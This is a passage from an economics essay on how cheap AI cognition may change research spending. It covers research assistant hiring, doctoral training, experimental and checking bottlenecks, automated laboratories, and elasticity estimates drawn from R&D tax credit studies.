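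This does not show that AI caused economists to hire more people. An economist may use AI on her most ambitious projects, which would have needed more assistants anyway. Disclosure is also voluntary, so the comparison group probably includes many papers whose authors used AI without mentioning it. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, found AI-generated writing in 29% of American science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026, but fewer than 5% disclosed any AI use. Economists may disclose AI use more often than doctoral students, but nobody knows how much more often.

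The estimate also depends on a few series and a few large teams. Disclosure varies so unevenly between series that Fourie's data are equivalent to only about 3.3 equally informative series. Leaving out papers that credit more than eight assistants shrinks the difference by about two fifths.

An acknowledgement also doesn't show how many hours an assistant worked or whether it reflects a separate job. An assistant who once spent a year on a single paper might now do short tasks for three, and receive three credits for the same year's work. The share of papers crediting an assistant has held steady, but paid hours could still have fallen. Fourie finds that the average number of credits per paper dipped in 2023 and was above its 2022 level by 2025, but he can't tell whether the increase came from new hiring or from economists sharing the same assistants among more papers.

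AI can also do an assistant's work without taking anyone's job. Fourie cites a study by Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang, who found that AI narrowed the productivity gap between economists with research assistants and those without. An economist who could never afford an assistant can now get some of the same help from a language model. In that case, more research gets done while spending on people stays the same.

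### Why professors hire pre-doctoral assistants

Many economics research assistants are pre-doctoral fellows, who work for a professor for a year or more before they apply for a PhD. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) calls their work "hope labour". They accept lower pay than they could earn in finance or technology because they hope for a strong recommendation letter. The professor gets skilled work at a low price, and has a reason to write honest letters, since a reputation for honesty attracts good assistants later.

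In Wang's model, AI can lower or raise the demand for such assistants, because it does some of their tasks by itself and makes them more productive at others. Professors need fewer assistants if the first effect dominates, but small teams of very able assistants become more valuable if the second does. Professors who want as many papers as possible automate routine work and use assistants as project managers, while those who want a few papers in the best journals look for assistants who can contribute ideas.

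The low price of hope labour gives professors a reason to keep assistants even when AI could do much of their work, but AI also makes the recommendation letter less valuable because PhD programmes have a fixed number of places. Suppose 200 applicants with excellent research records compete for 100 places. If AI helps another 200 applicants produce equally impressive records, each applicant's chance of admission falls from a half to a quarter. Assistants can then be worse off even though they have become more productive.

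Professors also find it harder to judge their assistants. A polished dataset or literature review used to be a sign of effort and skill, but an assistant can now use AI to produce one with little thought, which Wang calls "effort laundering". He expects professors to give more weight to original contributions and to work they can watch. Wang's model is purely theoretical, so it can explain why demand might rise or fall but can't predict which will happen.

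### Entry-level hiring outside universities

The best evidence that AI reduces junior hiring comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

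Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The losses were in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist their own work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and overall employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%.

*You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds a similar pattern in government data. Early-career employment in the industries most exposed to AI fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but because the firms were smaller, so the same number of hires made up a larger share of their workforce.

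Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education different occupations need, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than the ADP data. The study also covers all kinds of work, including software development and customer service, without isolating research, so it supports the replacement view mainly by analogy. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge from practice. A junior research assistant depends heavily on knowledge that can be taught, and Alice has much more knowledge from practice.

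Fourie's results needn't conflict with these. A company with a fixed amount of customer service to provide has little reason to provide more when it gets cheaper, whereas an economist can nearly always think of another test to run. His data also cover economists who keep producing papers, so they provide little evidence about departments that stopped hiring altogether.

### Research jobs and doctoral places

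Recent figures on research training and jobs look bad. *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* (Miller and Smith) reports that major American research universities accepted 15% fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025, after another large drop the year before. The American Institute of Physics counted 8% fewer first-year graduate students in physics departments in autumn 2025. *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions* (Ginther and Rosenbloom, 2026) says the United States has probably reached "peak postdoc".

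Economics departments expected to hire an average of 0.52 assistant professors each in 2025–26, after hiring 0.69 the year before and 0.81 the year before that, according to an American Economic Association memo (AEA 2025). Marginal Revolution's *Economics job market update* (2025) cites figures from the economist John List, according to which advertised jobs for economists fell by 20% in a year and those in the federal government fell by 71%.

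Most of this probably has little to do with AI. List blames the collapse in federal hiring on government cuts and a shutdown. Physics departments told AIP that changes in research funding and student visas had made it harder to plan admissions and support students. Ginther and Rosenbloom point to tighter immigration rules and rising pay. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 PhD students and postdocs in biomedicine shortly after the government began to disrupt research funding in early 2025. Barely half expected to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier.

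If AI were the main cause, losses should be worse in subjects such as mathematics and economics, where it can do most of the work, than in laboratory subjects. Yet physics and biomedicine, which need a lot of laboratory work, are in trouble too. A clearer sign of replacement would be professors hiring fewer students with the same grant money. National student counts can't show this because they also reflect changes in grant funding, and they leave out research jobs in companies. List's one bright spot was private-sector jobs such as consulting and research.

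AI may reduce the number of researchers at an earlier stage, by discouraging people from pursuing research careers. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports a survey by MIT doctoral students. Of the early-career mathematicians surveyed, 70% were reconsidering an academic future as AI advanced, and 76.3% expected academic posts to become harder to get. The respondents reported worries, not decisions, and mathematicians who feel strongly may have been more likely to answer.

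### What happens to training

Alice's students were also learning to do research, and the grant paid for that learning because their work was useful. Fourie describes a model by the economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo in which training continues only if beginners' work is worth at least as much as the time a senior spends supervising and teaching them. Suppose an assistant saves a professor 500 hours a year and takes 200 hours to supervise, a net gain of 300 hours. If AI lets her do the same work herself in 100 hours, the assistant saves her only those 100 hours but still takes 200 to supervise, so she loses 100 hours overall. She then has to consider teaching worthwhile for its own sake or stop doing it.

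Fourie's steady acknowledgements can't show how close economists are to that point, because an assistant would get the same thanks for building a dataset from raw files as for checking an AI's code. Building the dataset teaches an assistant to notice odd values and weak arguments, but one who checks an AI's code may learn to verify results without learning how to produce them.

Gross and colleagues compared graduates of the same programme in the same year and found that those whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. This may be an early sign that AI deprives students of practice they need, and Gross and colleagues think AI is displacing part of the work through which scientists develop expertise. But students who already planned to leave academia may simply have put less effort into writing, and the study can't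 distinguish between these explanations.

In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), the MIT mathematician Pavel Etingof and his colleague Slava Gerovitch propose that graduate schools judge students less by their papers and more by talks, discussion, oral examinations and joint work. They also suggest research labs where people think together and use AI, checking its output carefully. They expect mathematicians to remain useful for understanding and explaining what AI discovers. But this training takes a lot of senior people's time, which students' output would no longer make up for, so universities and funders would have to budget for the training as education.

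If they don't, the savings from replacing students could be temporary. Alice learned to write good research plans partly by carrying out other people's, and training her successor takes many years. A funder that stops paying for students saves money at once, but may later face a shortage of people who can choose good questions and judge the answers. Unless AI can also do this by then, their time will become more expensive, and so will the research that depends on it.

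## The view that spending moves to experiments and checking

When thinking gets cheap, good judgement stays expensive, and in most sciences so does testing ideas. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that AI agents make hypotheses abundant and fairly cheap, while finding out which are true remains slow and costly. If that is right, a growing share of research spending will go to laboratories, instruments, trials and people who check results, whether total spending rises or falls.

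The essay's main example is José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team spent nearly ten years discovering how one group of drug-resistant bacteria passes on its resistance. In 2024, before publishing the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, one of Google DeepMind's agents. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with his team's answer ranked first. Having that list at the start would have saved the team years. But Penadés recognised the right answer because his laboratory had already done the experiments, and a laboratory that began with the list would have had five explanations to test.

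### Research as a chain of tasks

Economists describe this situation with a research production function made up of separate tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) combine the tasks with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1. They call this a "weak link" function because the tasks that people do worst hold back the whole, so growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The idea goes back to William Baumol, who noticed in the 1960s that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share.

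Benjamin Jones, one of the three, later adapted the idea to a single laboratory or firm with a fixed budget. In the simplest version of the function in Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, research needs two equally important tasks, done in amounts a and b, and the output is

R = (½a^θ + ½b^θ)^(1/θ), with θ below 0.

The parameter θ sets the strength of the bottleneck, and σ equals 1 / (1 − θ), so a θ of −1 means a σ of 0.5. If data analysis (a) and experiments (b) both start at 1, R is also 1. With θ at −1 and experiments unchanged, a tenfold increase in analysis raises R to about 1.8, and an infinite increase raises it only to 2. If nobody runs any experiments, R is zero, however much analysis there is.

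Jones takes −1 as a typical value of θ because of estimates he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor made for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. This is the best support for the σ of 0.5 in the earlier worked example, but it is indirect because they compared different combinations of people, not combinations of people and machines.

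Jones also suggests a rough test, which is to ask whether progress exploded when one important task became vastly easier. His computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that pace. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones makes the same point about transistors. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. These comparisons are strong evidence against a high σ, though they can't distinguish 0.3 from 0.7. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a σ below 1 even for research on AI itself, where computers can run most of the experiments.

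### The floor under the cost of research

In the earlier example, research cognition made up 60% of the cost of research and everything else made up 40%, with a σ of 0.5. The table shows what happens in that example as cognition gets cheaper. The last column shows how much research a funder gets on a fixed budget.

| Price of cognition | Cost per unit of research | Cognition's share of that cost | Research from a fixed budget |
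|---|---|---|---|
| Original price | 100 | 60% | 1.0 |
| One tenth | 35 | 32% | 2.9 |
| One hundredth | 21 | 13% | 4.7 |
| One thousandth | 18 | 5% | 5.7 |
| Free | 16 | 0% | 6.3 |

Because the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, cognition's share of the cost of research falls towards zero as cognition gets cheaper. The first tenfold price cut lowers the cost of research by 65% of its original level, and the third lowers it by less than 4% of that level. With a fixed budget, the share spent on experiments, equipment and buildings grows from 40% to almost 100%.

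The floor is 16, below the 40 that everything other than cognition used to cost, because laboratories use free cognition to avoid experiments. With a σ of 0.5, they plan so much more carefully that each unit of research needs only 40% as much experimental work as before, and 40% of 40 is 16.

Google DeepMind's essay gives a small example of how this can happen. Gary Peltz of Stanford was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two candidates from his reading and expertise, and Co-Scientist, an AI agent, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his worked, and two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are far too few to measure σ, and the company chose the example. But a better list of candidates means fewer wasted tests.

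The floor depends heavily on the assumptions. If s is cognition's original share of the cost, the floor is

(1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ)).

With s at 60% and σ at zero, the floor would be 40% of the old price, because no amount of thinking could replace an experiment. With σ at 0.75, it would be below 3%. The floor also depends heavily on cognition's share of the cost. If σ is 0.5, free cognition would make research 99% cheaper in a field where cognition is 90% of the cost, such as some kinds of mathematics, but only 56% cheaper where it is a third. Jones reports that labour accounts for about two thirds of research costs in American and OECD figures, but this includes technicians and others whose work is partly manual. For an average laboratory, 60% is therefore probably on the high side, and the real floor may be higher.

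A floor also limits how much spending can fall or rise under the other two views. In the example, even free cognition reduces total spending only to 40% of its old level if the demand elasticity ε is 0.5, and raises it only to 250% if ε is 1.5. For spending to grow tenfold or fall almost to zero, σ or cognition's share would have to be much larger, or AI would also have to make the experiments cheaper.

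This view doesn't require spending on AI to fall. Spending on AI research labour started from almost nothing, so it can grow for years while total spending on cognition declines. Aghion and colleagues describe two opposing effects on machines' share of spending, which rises as machines take over more tasks and falls as they get cheaper. Google DeepMind expects laboratories to spend more on agents in total, because agents will take on longer and harder work.

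### Better AI, or AI that does more of the tasks

Jones starts from the present division of labour, in which people do much of the work and machines of all kinds account for about a third of the cost. If every existing machine became infinitely productive at what it already does, each research dollar would produce 2.25 times as much progress. But that third includes microscopes, particle accelerators, buildings and materials. If AI can do the work of only half of that third, infinitely intelligent AI would raise progress per dollar by just 44%.

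The gains are much larger if AI takes over tasks that people do now. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of researchers' tasks would multiply progress per dollar by up to 4, and automating 90% would multiply it by up to 225. The number of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. Looking at economic history, Jones and Tonetti similarly estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken on no new tasks, private businesses would have missed 87% of the productivity growth they achieved by 2023.

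So the 16% floor holds only as long as AI does none of the laboratory work. If machines also did half of the remaining work at negligible cost, the floor would drop to 4%. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, cites a model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

### What scientists report

The most direct evidence comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), which combines a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of over 2,600 specialised AI models (for predicting protein structures or the weather, for example) and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses,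 while about 25% had a shrinking one. 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years.

This fits the bottleneck view, though less well than it appears from the headline figures. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), nearly a quarter of the scientists said that physical experiments or data collection held them back, as did closer to a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering, but most were held back by something else.

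A longer backlog also doesn't have to increase spending, because funders will pay to test the next idea only if they think it's worth the price. Scientists had more ideas than they could test long before AI, and if an agent adds thirty mediocre hypotheses to a list of fifty good ones, the sensible response is to ignore the thirty. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't examine the quality of the new hypotheses, although he suspects many are worth considering.

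Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu's figures from the survey on time spent checking AI output. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. So for just over half of these scientists, checking uses a fairly small part of the saved time, at most a quarter.

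OpenAI's study had similar findings. Liao and colleagues classified the messages of 1,819 academic scientists and surveyed about 250 of them. The Chinese science reporter 许 (2026) gives the main results in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. The scientists thought their work would take nearly twice as long without AI, with coding taking nearly three times as long and developing ideas twice as long. About 45% said that having to check or correct the answers limited AI's value to them.

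OpenAI also asked them to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. Nearly all expected it sooner with AI, and about half expected it three to six years sooner, which would be a speed-up of between 1.4 and 2.5 times. That is far below the thousandfold gains that AI has made on some individual tasks, and close to what Jones calculates for AI that leaves most human tasks alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that the question measures expectations, not observed progress.

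Both studies come from companies that sell AI to scientists. Google and Google DeepMind ran the first with MIT FutureTech, a research group, and OpenAI ran the second. Google's team recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and OpenAI studied people who had signed up for its free ChatGPT plan for researchers. In both studies, the scientists estimated their own time savings. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, quoted by Xu, says that people judge their own productivity badly and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it.

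The companies have less reason to exaggerate how long people spend checking. That would make me trust those answers somewhat more, but they come from the same self-selected scientists. Google DeepMind also invests in automated laboratories, so finding a shortage of experiments partly suits its interests.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) used different data, from about 207,000 research sessions with the company's model Claude. According to the summary in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists use AI most where it already performs well, and not on the problems they consider hardest. This is consistent with the hard steps still being the bottleneck, but also with scientists not yet having tried new models on their hardest problems.

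### Who pays for checking

The cost of checking a result depends on the kind of result. A mathematician can translate a proof into Lean, a formal language, and have a computer verify it for very little money. A biologist who uses AI to predict a protein's function has to make the protein and test it in a living system, so checking the prediction means doing the experiment.

Much checking falls between these cases because it consists of reading an AI's work carefully. That reading is research cognition, and AI can take over some of it. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, pairs a program that writes proofs with another that looks for flaws and sends the proof back for revision. But Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist, warns that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output, and finding it may take a scientist with deep expertise. If AI learns to catch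 such errors reliably, this checking will get cheaper along with other research cognition. Otherwise, experts' time will become one of the bottlenecks.

Some checking never appears in a research budget. Journals mostly don't pay the scientists who review papers, so a surge in AI-assisted manuscripts takes up more of their time without changing measured spending. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid it. Funders face a similar surge in applications, and polished writing no longer helps them tell good ones from bad. Britain's Medical Research Council has gone back to interviewing shortlisted applicants, which takes more of senior scientists' time.

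Physical tests that involve running a furnace or recruiting patients always require a budget, so the prediction that spending will move to experiments and checking depends mainly on them.

### Laboratories that run themselves

One objection to this view is that robots will make experiments cheap too. Coey (2025) makes a general case against Baumol-style pessimism, arguing that production functions aren't fixed and that when one part of the economy becomes much more productive, people have a strong incentive to find substitutes for the parts that lag behind. If experiments come to absorb 90% of research budgets, anyone who can make them cheaper will have a very large market.

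The best-known attempt is the A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run to look for new materials. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a night there. Robots mix powders, grind them, bake them and scan the products with X-rays. In battery tests, they also measure how well the material conducts ions. An AI agent interprets each result and proposes the next round of experiments. The lab runs these rounds roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

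People still have to step in when the work stops because a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. A graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. Scientists also choose the direction of research, improve the machines and interpret the results.

Expert interpretation has proved the hardest part of experimental work to do without, and it became the scarce step once robots could make samples quickly. In 2023 the A-Lab's scientists reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials in days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected.

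James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual automated laboratories, told Hall that robots can run a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. He also said that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

Nobody has published a good figure for what an experiment costs in an automated laboratory compared with the same experiment done by hand, but the size of some investments is public. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of these laboratories, and Britain has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. Google DeepMind expects the full build-out to cost more than any single institution can afford, and it urges governments to share facilities, as they already do with large physics instruments. The American sum is less than a thousandth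 of what the federal government spends on research in a year, so public spending has hardly begun to shift towards automated laboratories.

In the worked example, if cognition is free and robots can do half of the remaining work at a tenth of the price, the floor falls from 16% to about 7% of the original cost of research. About three quarters of that 7% then goes to the half that robots can't do. Something similar has already happened in drug development, where cheap robotic screening didn't stop the cost of each approved drug from rising.

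Coey's point still holds over a long enough period. Incentives to automate animal studies or replace them with simulations will grow as those studies take up more of the budget. But building a new kind of laboratory takes years and a lot of money, which also counts as research spending. An attempt to remove the bottleneck could therefore raise spending on experiments well before it lowers their price.

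### Steps that money cannot hurry

Many bottlenecks are shortages that more spending can relieve. Scientists who wait months for time on a microscope or an X-ray source would wait less if funders bought more of these instruments. Google DeepMind suggests renting out bench space and instrument time at public laboratories to researchers who have computer-generated predictions to test.

Other steps, such as growing cell lines and running chemical reactions, take time at any price. More money can shorten some medical trials but not others. A trial that counts heart attacks can reach an answer sooner by recruiting more patients, but one that tests whether a treatment still works after five years has to last at least five years. Codreanu expects clinical testing and the repetition of experiments to remain even if the models get very good.

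Suppose a new treatment takes ten years to develop: four of reading, planning and analysis, two of laboratory work and waiting for equipment, and four of following patients. If AI makes the reading, planning and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 years. If the funder also pays to double laboratory capacity, and that halves the laboratory time, it takes 5.4 years. Even if everything except following patients were instant, the project would take four years.

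A shortage of microscopes leads funders to spend more, because they can buy more microscopes. A four-year wait doesn't have the same effect, since paying more for a trial won't make it end sooner. However, a funder with three treatments to test can test them all at once and have its answers in four years instead of twelve. The total cost is the same, but annual spending triples while the trials run. This works only if the treatments are independent. If the second is meant to improve on the first, its designers need the first trial's results before they can begin.

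## How strongly research spending responds to its price

The most direct measurements of the demand elasticity, ε, come from tax relief for research. Governments often change the rules, which changes the after-tax cost of research, and economists can measure how much more research firms do when it gets cheaper. *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33 of the 38 mostly rich countries in the OECD offered such relief in 2023, up from 19 in 2000.

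### From a tax credit to an elasticity

Suppose a company pays 25% tax on its profit and spends $100 on research. Deducting the $100 saves it $25 in tax, so the research costs it $75. A 15% tax credit would lower that to $60. The company also pays tax on whatever the research earns, so to break even it needs to earn $100 without the credit and $80 with it. The credit therefore lowers the tax price of research from 1 to 0.80.

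Other studies use the "user cost" of research. Rao and Simcoe, in *Tax Incentives for Research & Development*, define it as the tax price multiplied by the sum of the real interest rate and the rate at which knowledge goes out of date. If those two rates are 5% and 15%, each dollar's worth of knowledge costs a firm 20 cents a year without the credit and 16 cents with it. The credit lowers both the tax price and the user cost by 20%, so elasticities based on either are comparable. If a 10% fall in either leads firms to do about 5% more research than similar firms whose price didn't change, ε is about 0.5.

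The studies measure research by what firms spend on it before tax relief. This works as a measure of quantity because tax relief doesn't directly change what a chemist or a centrifuge costs, so 5% more spending before relief pays for roughly 5% more research. The amount firms pay after relief corresponds to total spending in the AI case, and it rises only if ε is above 1. If ε is exactly 1, each dollar of relief produces a dollar of extra research, and if ε is below 1, firms keep part of the relief.

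Economists also have to deal with reverse causality, because a firm's tax price can depend on how much research it does. Rao and Simcoe give the example of a 20% credit on only the first $100 of research. Firms that spend more than $100 face the highest price for an additional dollar, so in a naive comparison, a higher price would appear to make firms do more research. Appelt and colleagues avoid this by calculating what each firm's tax price would have been under the new year's rules if its research had stayed the same as the year before. Only a change in the rules can change this hypothetical price, so they use it to isolate the part of the actual price change that firms didn't cause.

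### An average of about 0.5

Appelt and colleagues used records on about 35,000 firms a year in 19 OECD countries, from 2000 to 2021. The records are confidential and can't leave their countries, so national teams ran the same code on their own data and shared averages for groups of firms of similar size in the same industry. The main estimates use 14 of the countries. Eleven had tax relief and records of which firms received it. The other three (Germany, Israel and Switzerland) had no tax relief during the period and serve as a comparison.

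If the tax price falls by the same percentage for every firm, ε for business research as a whole is about 0.5. A dollar of tax relief produces about 60 cents of extra research (66 cents in the paper's conclusion), and firms keep the rest.

The average covers firms that respond very differently. In the table, small firms have 10 to 49 employees, medium firms 50 to 249, and large firms 250 or more. Research-intensive firms are those in groups where research staff make up an above-median share of employees.

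| Type of firm | Share of firms doing research | Share of research spending | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, less research-intensive | 29% | 4% | 1.5 |
| Small, research-intensive | 29% | 8% | 1.1 |
| Medium, less research-intensive | 17% | 6% | 1.2 |
| Medium, research-intensive | 14% | 14% | 0.8 |
| Large, less research-intensive | 6% | 16% | 0.5 |
| Large, research-intensive | 6% | 53% | 0.1 |

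The relevant average ε for total spending weights these groups by how much research they do. It is about 0.5, which is low because 6% of the firms do over half of the research and barely respond to price. Weighting the groups by their number of firms instead gives about 1.1, which would mean that cheaper research slightly raises spending.

The most important estimate here is the one for large firms, and it is uncertain. Appelt and colleagues estimate an ε of 0.3 for all large firms together, which they can't distinguish statistically from zero. But the 95% confidence interval extends only to about 0.7, still below the break-even value of 1. Because large firms might take longer to adjust, Appelt and colleagues also estimated long-run responses, and small and medium firms still responded far more strongly than large ones.

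Part of the explanation is that small firms have trouble borrowing. A bank can't repossess what a scientist knows, so it is reluctant to lend money for her salary. It will lend more readily against a building or a machine. Accordingly, small firms' spending on salaries and materials responds more than large firms' does, but their spending on research equipment and buildings responds about equally. Groups with younger firms, which also struggle to borrow, respond more strongly too. Research-intensive firms may respond less because research is the core of their business, whereas other firms can buy technology instead of developing it.

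The data don't include the United States or China. Large firms do 88% of American business research, compared with about 70% in the sample. If large and small American firms respond like those in the sample, ε for American business is probably below 0.5.

### Why studies of individual firms find more

Several well-designed studies of single countries find much larger responses. Rao (2016), in *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?*, used confidential American tax returns from 1981 to 1991 and found that a 10% fall in the user cost led the average firm to raise its ratio of research spending to sales by 19.8%, an ε of about 2.

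Two British studies examined a 2008 reform that raised the size limit below which firms qualified for more generous tax relief. Guceri and Liu compared firms that gained from the reform with similar firms that didn't, before and after the change, and found an ε of 1.6. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared firms just below the new limit with firms just above it and found an ε of 4.1. Both studies were careful, but their estimates differ widely, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on either.

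Appelt and colleagues think these results are compatible with a low average response. Rao's study gives every firm equal weight, and most firms are small. The British studies cover firms near the boundary between medium and large. Neither provides much evidence about the very large firms that do most research.

Another part of the gap comes from firms that never claim their relief. In an average country, fewer than half of eligible firms claim it, because the rest don't know about it or think it isn't worth the paperwork and the risk of an audit. Older studies of whole countries assumed that every eligible firm claimed, so they overestimated how far the price had fallen and underestimated the response to it. Correcting for this raises the estimates by about 60%. Incomplete uptake also matters for AI, because some firms will be slow to use it. The value of 0.5 for ε describes the response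 to the price that firms actually pay. ε is only 0.3 when measured against the relief they could have claimed.

Economists still disagree about which value of ε to use. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) cites an influential survey from 2000 that put ε near 1, and a later analysis of 52 studies that found only a weak response to public support after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. Using values from 1 to 4, the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) concludes that the American credit, which lowers the user cost by 8.6%, raises research by 8.6% to 34.3%. With an ε of 0.5, the increase would be about 4%.

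*The Bang for the Buck* (Ignaszak, Robbins and Sedláček, 2025) finds that ignoring the differences between firms makes tax relief look much less effective than it is, and that relief for young firms does the most for economic growth. This is consistent with a low ε for total spending, because a young firm can contribute a lot to growth while doing little of the country's research.

### Research that moves instead of growing

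A government that lowers the price of research may attract research from elsewhere. Wilson (2005), in *Beggar thy Neighbor?*, studied the tax credits that American states offered between 1981 and 2004. When the user cost of research in a state fell by 1%, research there eventually rose by about 2.5%. But when the user cost fell by 1% in neighbouring states, research in the first state fell by about 2.7%. Nearly all of the gain from a state's credit came at other states' expense, so the net national effect was close to zero.

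AI gets cheaper in many places at once, so the net effect is the one that matters. Wilson's net estimate implies an ε of about zero, which is probably too low, because research moves between neighbouring states more easily than between countries and because the estimate is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers. But multinational companies can also move research across borders. If some of the response that Appelt and colleagues measured is research that would otherwise have happened in another country, the worldwide ε is below 0.5.

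### Research at half the price

Suppose all business research became half as expensive, like the drug company's search in the opening example. With an ε of 0.5, firms would do 41% more research, and their spending on it would fall to 71% of its old level. In the worked example, spending fell to 59% with the same ε. The evidence from tax relief therefore suggests that firms would do more research but spend less on it.

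A large drug company would probably cut its spending by more than the average firm. If the price of research halved, a large company with an ε of 0.1 would do about 7% more research and spend 46% less. A small firm with an ε of 1.5 would do 2.8 times as much research and spend 41% more.

These values apply to the cost of a whole unit of research, including experiments. If cognition makes up 60% of that cost, a 10% fall in the price of cognition lowers the cost of research by about 6%, and firms do about 3% more research. The values also apply only to business, so they are of little use for estimating how public budgets would respond.

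### Scientists' pay

In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee argued that much of government spending to encourage research ends up as higher pay for scientists and engineers. As Rao and Simcoe summarise his reasoning, scientists are scarce, so when tax relief leads firms to expand their research, they compete for the same people and drive up their pay. Some of the extra spending therefore buys no additional research.

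Fornaro describes a study of OECD countries by Wolff and Reinthaler in which subsidies raised research spending by more than they raised the number of research jobs. This is some evidence that part of the extra spending goes to higher pay. However, higher pay can't account for the whole response, because firms that spend more on research generally also file more patents.

Higher pay for researchers can lead a study to overstate ε. Suppose the tax price falls by 10%, but higher pay raises the cost of research by 3%. *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) reports that labour makes up 54% of the cost of federally funded civilian research in the United States. At that share, pay would have to rise by about 5.5% to raise costs by 3%. Firms would then face a net price fall of about 7%. If a study records 5% more spending, three points of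 that are higher costs and only two are additional research. The study would report an ε of 5/10, or 0.5, but the true value is 2/7, or about 0.3.

AI labour is much less scarce than human researchers' labour. A firm that wants twice as much can usually buy it at the posted price if computing capacity keeps up. Firms would therefore keep the full benefit of a 10% fall in the cost of research and do about 3% more of it, rather than the 2% more they do when higher pay absorbs some of the saving. Total spending would fall by about 7%, whereas an ε of 0.5 predicts a fall of 5%. Goolsbee's argument therefore implies that cheap AI should produce more research than an equally large tax cut, and that the ε in tax studies is too high for predicting total spending. However, pay could still rise for people whose work AI can't do.

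### Other differences between tax relief and cheap AI

Firms can relabel ordinary costs as research to claim tax relief. This inflates the measured response, which is another reason to expect a lower ε for AI. Rao and Simcoe cite a study of Chinese firms in which about a quarter of reported research was relabelled, though they think the share is lower in countries with weaker incentives and stricter audits.

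The timing of tax relief has the opposite effect. A firm that makes no profit often can't use a tax credit until years later. *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States* (Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) found that the average firm gained 36 cents in tax benefits per dollar of research, but young, small firms with losses gained only 23 cents. Appelt and colleagues had to assume that every firm made enough profit to use its relief, so they may understate how strongly loss-making firms would respond to a price cut that helps them immediately, such as a cheaper AI subscription.

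Tax relief can also be withdrawn. The American credit was officially temporary from 1981 until 2015, and it lapsed several times. A firm has less reason to start a ten-year research programme if the lower price might last only two years. If firms expect AI to stay cheap, they should respond more strongly than they did to the credit.

### A much larger fall in price

The American credit lowers the user cost by 8.6%, while the worked example assumes a 65% fall in the cost of research. A firm might ignore an 8.6% fall because reorganising its laboratories would cost more than it would save, but it could hardly ignore a 65% fall. This suggests that ε is higher for AI, at least at first.

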